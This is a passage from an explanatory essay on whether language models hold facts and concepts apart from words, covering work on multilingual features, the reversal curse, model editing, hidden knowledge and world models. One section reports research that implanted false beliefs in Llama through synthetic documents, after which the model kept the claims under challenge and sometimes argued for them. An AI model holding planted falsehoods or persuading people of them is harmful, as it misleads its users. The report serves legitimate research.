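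Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, which other languages have no single word for. The shared part that survived the averaging might also be the English word "book" rather than a concept. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work by Wendler and others, who read predictions off the middle layers and found the English word there before the word in the target language. The definitions don't rule out this possibility, because the English word would be enough to produce them.

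In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the same sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". They traced which *features* led to the answer. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers can label by what sets it off, such as talk of opposites. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 contributed enough to appear in all three traces.

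They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a word for "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness instead, with features for heat, made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features for the language changed only the language of the answer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports changing a model's output language by altering a small set of features, in this case in the final layers.

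The synonym features worked only at about four times their usual strength or more, so the experiment may not show exactly how the model normally works. Anthropic's researchers also found that English has a special status, since the features for largeness often push more directly towards "large" and "big" than towards the French or Chinese words. But they think the features themselves are multilingual, which would mean that the model's shared content is not just English, even though English words are the easiest for it to produce.

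Anthropic measured how many features a paragraph shares with its translation, compared with an unrelated paragraph. Most of the shared features were in the middle layers, with language-specific features at either end. Anthropic also reports that larger models share more features between languages. But a later update by Jermyn and Gurnee, *Features & In-context learning*, found that the measured overlap rises with text length. One explanation they consider is that the measure picks up activity unrelated to the meaning, so the exact amount of overlap isn't very informative.

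The interventions are stronger evidence of shared content, because a change taken from an English prompt would not affect a model's output in Chinese if the model stored each language's expressions separately, with nothing in common between them.

### Facts that don't cross over

A model may use the same concept of a book in every language without having the same facts about a particular book in each. Fierro and others found that large parts of factual recall also work independently of the language. Even so, models recall different facts in different languages.

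*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models released in 2025, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers asked each question many times with varied wording, converted the answers into English and compared how often each answer came up in each language. They found the answers "systematically unstable" across languages.

*SWORD* (2026) instead tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models could reject false statements about organisations, and found that their ability to do so also depended on the language. Most of the models also rejected plausible falsehoods more often than nonsensical ones. This is odd if they check each statement against a stored fact, since nonsense should be at least as easy to reject.

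When a model's answers differ between languages, the names are often the cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, found that a model's answers agree across languages much more often when it can translate the names of the things involved. Adding the English name to a question in another language made the model more accurate and more consistent. In such cases the model evidently had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the foreign name. Similarly, O'Leary may know many things about Venus as "Hesperus" but be unable to answer the same questions about "Phosphorus".

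Liu and colleagues' results are mixed. A model can use the same fact in several languages, which a stock of expressions alone wouldn't allow, but some expressions retrieve the fact and others don't. Ohmer and colleagues cite Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, who found in 2023 that knowledge was more consistent between languages that shared more word pieces. This suggests that some of the consistency came from similar spelling.

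Some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures of expression. *PolyFact* (2026), which compares ways of training models to recall facts across languages, describes models that give the right answer in English when asked in another language that uses the same alphabet. A test that accepted only the name in the question's language would count these answers as a lack of knowledge. Researchers who converted every answer into English avoided this problem.

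### From A to B but not back

"Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" are true in exactly the same circumstances. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on a sentence like the first may be unable to answer a question that requires the second.

"The Reversal Curse" used invented celebrities, so that the models couldn't already know about them. It trained versions of GPT-3 on short sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The table shows how often the largest version gave the right answer to new prompts.

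| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers trained a model on sentences that put a name before a description, then prompted it with the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders during training, which might have shown the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help either.

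The prompts that produced the 96.7% used wordings the model hadn't seen in training, so what it learned carried over to new wordings, though not to the reverse order. Training on many paraphrases in one order taught it something more general than a sentence, but less than the knowledge that a certain person and a certain director are the same.

Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When asked about the parents it had named, it identified their celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text.

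Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem is with what training leaves in the weights. Next-token training explains this quite well. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" adjusts the weights so that "Alice" and "husband" make "Bob" more probable, but nothing rewards the model for making "Alice" more probable after "Bob" and "wife".

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove this for a network with a single layer, under simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the network is a table of scores, with a column for each name in the question and a row for each possible answer. With only one couple, and with Alice before Bob in both the columns and the rows, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives a table like the one on the left:

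$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 links the question about Alice to the answer "Bob". The entry for the reverse, at the top right, is 0, so a question about Bob's wife has no preferred answer. Ma and colleagues add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. These force the two entries on the diagonal to be positive. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits, in a precise mathematical sense, and when three entries are 1, the simplest choice for the fourth is also 1. The table on the right therefore links Bob to Alice, although no sentence did. The words "husband" and "wife" determine which of the two names is the answer, and the proof assumes the network already treats these words as opposites. In an experiment with a real model of a billion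 weights, the extra sentences raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

Most other repairs make the model predict in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. They argue that more ordinary text won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare no matter how much text there is. Some models with other training objectives are less affected. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

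A model that answers in both directions might still have learned two separate facts, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had learned to answer reversed questions by training to fill in hidden words. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, these models scored 86.4% with one training method and 45.0% with another. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

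They then compared the internal activity for a fact with the activity for its reverse. The two were far apart, though they should be close if the model had one representation of the fact. A probe also failed to find a regular step from a fact to its reverse. With one method, it couldn't distinguish the step to the reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they acknowledge that a simple probe could have missed a more complicated link. They didn't examine the repair by Ma and colleagues, in which the reverse link comes from the forward one, at least in the single-layer case.

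This counts against the strongest version of the view that models hold knowledge in internal representations, according to which a single state would be used to answer every question about a fact. It fits Budding's more careful version better, because in these models one mechanism seems to handle many wordings of a fact and another seems to handle the fact in reverse.

### How consistent people are

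People's recall also depends partly on form. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found lists harder to recall in reverse. But they know of no effect in people as large as a drop to zero. Someone who learns who the first woman in space was can normally also say what she is known for when given her name.

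Ohmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that bilingual people keep the forms of words separate between languages but share the meanings. They also cite a 1990 study by Au and Glusman, in which children accepted two names for one object if the names came from different languages, but not if they came from the same one. GPT-3.5 was, if anything, more consistent across English paraphrases than across translations, and Ohmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model separates form and meaning differently from people. The comparison is loose, because accepting a new name is a different task from giving the same answer to a reworded or translated question.

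These studies therefore don't provide a human figure to compare with the 61.5%. To get one, researchers would have to ask people the downhill questions twice in different words, and bilingual people once in each language. Whether people knew the answers would also matter, since someone who remembers the 1988 medallists should name the same skier both times, while someone guessing may not.

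## Do models hold facts apart from the sentences that taught them?

A model that answers a question in many wordings may have read the answer in many wordings. To find out whether it has learned the fact as well as the sentences, researchers have changed a fact inside a model without giving it new text, taught models falsehoods to see how far they spread, trained models on hints to a fact that no training text states, and looked for answers that a model has but never writes. Each result could also mean that the model has only learned which expressions go with which.

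### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and ran it three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run, the model predicted "Seattle". On the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. On the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one token in one layer. If this brought "Seattle" back, the activity at that point helped the model recall the fact.

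Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the network's *feed-forward* parts, which process each token separately, and little came from attention.

Meng and colleagues then treated one feed-forward part as a lookup table. A matrix $W$ turns a key $k$, which stands for the subject, into a value $v$, which carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value $v_*$ that made the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that the Space Needle's key $k_*$ produced this value:

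$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts as small as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum (0, 1), that $C$ changes nothing, and that the three rows stand for Seattle, Paris and Rome. The edit is then

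$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column, for the Space Needle, now gives Paris instead of Seattle, and the output for the Colosseum is still Rome. In a real model the keys overlap, so an edit also slightly affects similar subjects.

In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Meng and colleagues also report that their edits carried over to other wordings without changing the model's answers about other subjects. Budding uses an example from this line of work, the relocated Eiffel Tower, as evidence for shared mechanisms.

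The edit may only have replaced one association with another. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would also conclude that it is in France and that visitors to Seattle can't go up it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and built a set of tests for them. They found that the leading editing methods often failed to change the related facts.

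A successful edit doesn't even show that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the places where restoring activity matters most are not necessarily the best places to edit.

However, missing ripple effects are weak evidence about how the model held the original fact. After the edit, its weights still contain everything else it learned about a tower in Seattle, and nothing has made that consistent with the edited fact. It is also often unclear what else should change. If the Space Needle is in Paris, somebody may have moved it there, or it may always have been there and Seattle never had a tower.

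These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods have not solved the problem. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) suggests that a change spreads mainly to facts close to the edited fact in the model's internal space, which may not be the facts that logically follow from it. Researchers are still working on this, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

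### Teaching a model something false

A model can also learn a new fact the way it learned its old ones, by training on text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such training to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. A false claim can't be knowledge, but its source is easier to trace, because the model is unlikely to have learned it anywhere else.

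One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including some of its consequences. A language model then turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried AlphaEdit, a much newer editing method than the one Meng and colleagues used, and the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

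The tests of how far a claim spread used tasks that depended on it only indirectly. In the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompts generally led the model to rely on the false claim, though less consistently when the claim was absurd. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim but not a coherent picture.

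Training on documents and prompting had much more different effects when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Thinking for longer made little difference. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

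*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. It describes training a model to treat the facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but facts in the prompt still held up less well in an argument than facts the model had learned in training.

On the deflationary reading, the model never had to infer any consequences because the documents already contained them. Some may have mentioned worn-out ovens, and a model trained on those could predict high maintenance costs without any belief about cakes. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of the original description, as one would expect if the model learned the consequences separately.

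The oven code is harder to explain this way, since it looks very different from the training documents. It is also harder to explain why the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of an inverse square law, affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But the gravity result would be better evidence if the researchers had removed every document that mentioned the consequence they were testing.

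The gravity claim was also one of the least stable. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly said the law was wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More plausible claims, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour, were more stable. If the model stored only separate sentences, a claim's plausibility should make no difference, so this may show that the model's facts constrain each other. But text about gravity is also far more common than news about one golfer, so the inverse cube law conflicted with many more sentences.

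Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, using a probe trained to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge. The probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims that appeared only in a prompt, which the model would soon abandon, so this result is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

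For a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, trained probes to identify the false ones, and tested the probes on subjects they hadn't seen. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Even where a probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed.

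### A city that no sentence named

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on text that implied a fact without stating it, whereas the documents about cakes stated the claim outright. They gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these and other cities. A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

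One such distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, so no single sentence is enough to locate it. A second distance, from another known city, usually narrows the location to two points, and a third can rule out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a short distance couldn't reveal the answer. They also altered the distances slightly so that the model couldn't match them exactly with figures it had memorised. They trained ten versions of GPT-3.5, each on about 5,000 examples per hidden city.

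They then asked each model directly which city City 50337 was, without showing it any distances or letting it reason in writing first. The models gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only the list of five cities and picked one at random would have been right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. They were asked which food was common in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, and gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

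GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. The trained model therefore probably worked out the city during training, or did something that served the same purpose, rather than remembering the distances and working out the city only when asked.

A more modest explanation is also possible. GPT-3.5 already had a vector for "Paris" that helped it predict distances from Paris. The easiest way to predict distances from City 50337 may have been to give this new name a similar vector, which would also have linked it to French food. The model would then have learned only that the two names are used in similar ways, as O'Leary might if he noticed that everything people say about Hesperus's position also fits Phosphorus.

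This explanation fits the view that meaning consists of relations among expressions, but not the view that a model only stores and recombines the sentences it has read. No sentence in this training text identified City 50337 as Paris, yet the model could do so.

Treutlein and colleagues also trained each model on individual flips of a coin that landed on heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine many examples to learn the bias. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias. But those trained on the 80% coin gave 80% a higher probability than the others did, which let the researchers identify a model's coin in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

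In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 was trained on individual input-output pairs from simple functions, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. It could then often define the function, for example as "divide by three and round down", and work out inputs from outputs, though it had been trained only to predict outputs from inputs. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the model managed it because it could already invert simple functions, whereas the name of an invented film director can't be derived from anything.

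In these experiments, each model trained on thousands of examples of one narrow task, which is very different from picking up scattered hints in ordinary text. Success varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But even one success shows that a model can learn a fact that none of its training sentences expressed. Of the experiments on training, these are the hardest to explain as stored sentences.

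### Answers a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also have facts that they fail to express. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for both a model's output and its internal activity. Their solution was to take a set of right and wrong answers to a question and check how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and $S$ is the score, then

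$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{|\Omega|}$$

The score can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or it can come from a probe on the model's internal activity. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

Among other questions, they asked Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three scores for each answer.

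| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" last, so $K$ is 3/8. When the model instead judges whether a proposed answer is true, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so $K$ is 1.

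A random ranking of these six answers would have a one in fifteen chance of putting the two right ones on top, so this example is weak evidence by itself. The main evidence comes from a larger test, in which the researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its advantage averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

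For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. These cases resemble having a word on the tip of one's tongue, or the case of S.A., who understood many words that he couldn't say.

The researchers trained the probe on separate questions and took care that these gave away none of the test answers, so that it would not learn the tested facts itself. The added answers came from a database and perhaps looked more official than the model's own, but the probe had no opportunity to learn to prefer them for that reason, because all the answers in its training came from the models. Its correct examples were answers that the model gave readily, which should if anything have biased it against answers that the model never gave.

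The deflationary reading of this experiment is more convincing. "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses" presumably occur together in some texts, and a faint trace of that association could be enough for a probe to rank "Volvo Buses" above wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording and didn't check whether the models knew related facts, such as that Volvo Buses makes buses. So the result doesn't show that the hidden information would survive rewording or that the models could draw inferences from it.

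The information also doesn't meet the use condition for representation, at least during ordinary answering, because the model answers "BMW" as if the information weren't there. The experiment does refute the idea that we can find out what a model has learned just by collecting what it writes. Asking differently closes part of the gap, since the models were better at judging answers than at producing them. But using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%.

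### What a model can put into words

If a model contains more than it writes, something must distinguish the information that it can express from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for this difference in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in the activity $h$ at one layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the activity in the final layer, at that token and at later ones $t'$. They then averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

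$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They used this average and the weights that turn final activity into token scores to obtain one direction in the internal activity for each token on the model's list. Activity in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later, across many different texts. Because of the averaging, the directions capture what the model could say if the occasion arose, rather than what it is about to say in one particular text. At any point, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active. The *J-space* is the set of all states that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

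When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction becomes active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced this direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. They also replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each for China. Swaps succeeded less often across a wider range of concepts, in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 with a stronger swap.

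The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents. When the researchers extracted a concept's activity by a different method, only 6 to 7% of its variance lay in the J-space. In a task where the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping this part put the new concept among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the part outside changed it in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed, so most of the outside part's effect depended on the J-space too.

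The model still relies heavily on content outside the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, it could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named French and Victor Hugo but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, although no number words were active in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared there, and changing them changed the answer. The model seems to use the same information in two ways, only one of which involves a form it can readily put into words.

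Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active J-space directions altogether. The model still did well at multiple-choice questions and at finding answers in a given text, but did much worse at summaries, translation and questions that require an intermediate step. The effect on factual recall is less clear. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space, but suppressing these directions sharply lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Some of those questions may require an intermediate step, or naming an answer from memory may depend on the J-space more than choosing one from a list does.

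These findings count strongly against the view that a model goes straight from the words of a question to the words of an answer. But the intermediate step in the spider result may just be the unspoken word "spider", which is associated with "legs" and "8". The method can't rule this out, since it finds only directions that correspond to tokens. It also found English words when the model was answering in Chinese, and changing "big" to "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. So, as in the translation experiments with Llama 2, the shared step may be an English word. It would then resemble the inner speech that some researchers suspect in aphasic patients who reason well.

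The Spanish and line-length results are different because the model keeps using information after researchers have changed the matching word, or when no such word is active. They are the best evidence here that content can guide a model separately from the words for it. However, the language of a passage and the length of a line are facts about text, so someone who thinks models know only about expressions can accept both results.

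Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, although Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. The method also misses concepts that have no single token, such as "prompt injection", and doesn't show how concepts combine, for example whether the eight legs belong to the spider. A model may therefore find some of the content that the method places outside the J-space easy to express, but only in a phrase or sentence.

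## Does what a model reads change what it takes to be so?

Most of the facts in the last section came from training, which changes a model's weights. Reading a message doesn't change the weights. If a user writes that she has moved her key from the box to the drawer, anything the model learns from this must be in its internal activity. A dynamic relation requires a state distinct from the sentence. The sentence must change that state in the way its meaning requires, and the state must then affect what the model writes. It must also be possible to revise which words are paired with which contents.

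### One word in two sentences

Attention gives "bat" one vector in a sentence about baseball and another in a sentence about caves. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) asks which theory of meaning would describe this procedure, assuming that models interpret what they read.

Philosophers disagree about how much context affects what words contribute to a sentence's content. "The Netherlands is flat" is true if we are comparing countries but false if we are comparing it with a snooker table. *Radical contextualists* infer that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of a sentence's content until context has modified it. *Minimalists* hold that standing meanings can combine directly into a literal content, even if the speaker also conveys something else.

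Grindrod places models between the two. Every token starts with a standing vector, which seems to be informative by itself. In BERT, the standing vectors closest to that of "horse" include those of "horses", "dog" and "cattle". Grindrod sees no difference in kind between a token's standing vector and its adjusted vector, since both are lists of numbers of the same length. But attention is practically certain to change the standing vector, so the standing meaning almost never enters the interpretation unchanged.

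He finds a similar mixture in how models treat *polysemy*, where one word has several related senses, as "book" does for an object and its contents. Some theories give such a word a core meaning that context modifies, while others give it a region of a continuous space of meanings. A model has both a core vector for the word and an unlimited range of vectors adjusted by context. Oddly, it treats unrelated senses the same way. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", as if the word started with a single meaning that mixed the geological and musical senses.

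The argument from vector length is weak. In a model that writes from left to right, a word's final vector is used to predict the next token, so it may contain a different sort of information from the word's initial vector, even though both have the same format. Static accounts also allow for context-dependence. Moreover, a vector may change without a change in what the model takes to be true. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "Birds fly" differ when the sentence follows "London is the capital of England", which has nothing to do with birds.

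Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that attention in most chatbots brings in information only from earlier tokens. If "John saw a bat" is followed by "It was made of wood", the second sentence can't change the vector for "bat". Any correction has to be in the vectors for later tokens. If such a model keeps track of a changing situation, it can't do so by overwriting an earlier vector.

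### A chest that nobody calls empty

Suppose a chest contains only a key, and then we read "You pick up the key." We can infer that the chest is now empty. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether models track such consequences. They took the idea of an information state from dynamic semantics and trained probes to read these states from the internal activity of two models, BART and T5.

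They used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld generates simple adventure games, in which a player moves through rooms and handles objects. The researchers trained the models further on these texts, then trained a simple probe to classify statements such as "the chest is open" as true or false. In TextWorld the probe could also classify a statement as "unknown", since the player may not yet have found out whether the old key fits the door.

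The table gives the percentages of complete situations and of single beakers or objects (including pairs of objects) that the probe got entirely right.

| Method | Alchemy, whole situation | Alchemy, one beaker | TextWorld, whole situation | TextWorld, one object or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
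| Guess that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the commonest final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The scores for single objects were high, but the guesses also did well. The scores for whole situations are better evidence, because neither the guesses nor the untrained network came close to T5. But the probe still made at least one error in most of the Alchemy situations.

The researchers then changed the state without changing the text. They ran the model on a description of several beakers followed by an instruction that emptied the first, and again on the same description followed by an instruction that emptied the second. In the first run, they replaced the activity for the words describing the second beaker with the corresponding activity from the second run. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the combined activity should represent them that way.

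With this activity, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the two unaltered runs. So the model's next sentence depended on something the researchers could change separately from the words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence for an approximate representation, which seems fair. The experiment used artificially generated text, and Li, Nye and Andreas say they don't know whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the state or in how the models used it.

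BART and T5 also have an advantage over left-to-right models. The part of these models that reads the text uses the context both before and after each word, so the vectors for the opening description of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. The probe found the beaker's final contents in those vectors. A left-to-right model has to store this information somewhere else.

A state that changes with every new word might depend on the words and not on what they mean. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of sentences that help to separate the two. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If we replace "successful" with "available", "he" is George. The researchers put the vector for the last word of one version into the other while the model was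 working out the pronoun. Doing this in the early layers made the model switch its choice. Exchanging the vectors of near-synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no significant effect.

One would expect this if the change depended on meaning. The researchers also tried sentences in which grammar alone determined the pronoun. In those, the information took a more direct route from the verb, so they hadn't simply found the mechanism the model uses for all pronouns. But ALBERT, the model they examined most closely, chose correctly in both versions of only 31.5% of the pairs. GPT-4 did so for 51.0%, or 67.3% when it reasoned in writing first, and people did so for 94.1%. These figures are from 2023, so little can be inferred from them about how well current models do.

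### A board behind a list of moves

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move recorded as "D3" can therefore change squares other than D3, and which moves are legal depends on the whole board.

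Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of the squares played, drawn from the 60 where players can place discs, without the rules or a picture of the board. On games it hadn't seen, the move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory doesn't explain this, because when the researchers retrained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

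They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Simple probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but more flexible ones got only 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the flexible probes got about 26% wrong, so their accuracy on the trained network didn't come from the probes alone.

The simple probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A simple probe can read the board if its categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty". This makes sense because the rules are the same for black and white, but it means that a disc that doesn't change colour still switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

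To find out whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activity so that the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged against the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned from any game which moves were legal in those positions, so it must have derived them from the altered state.

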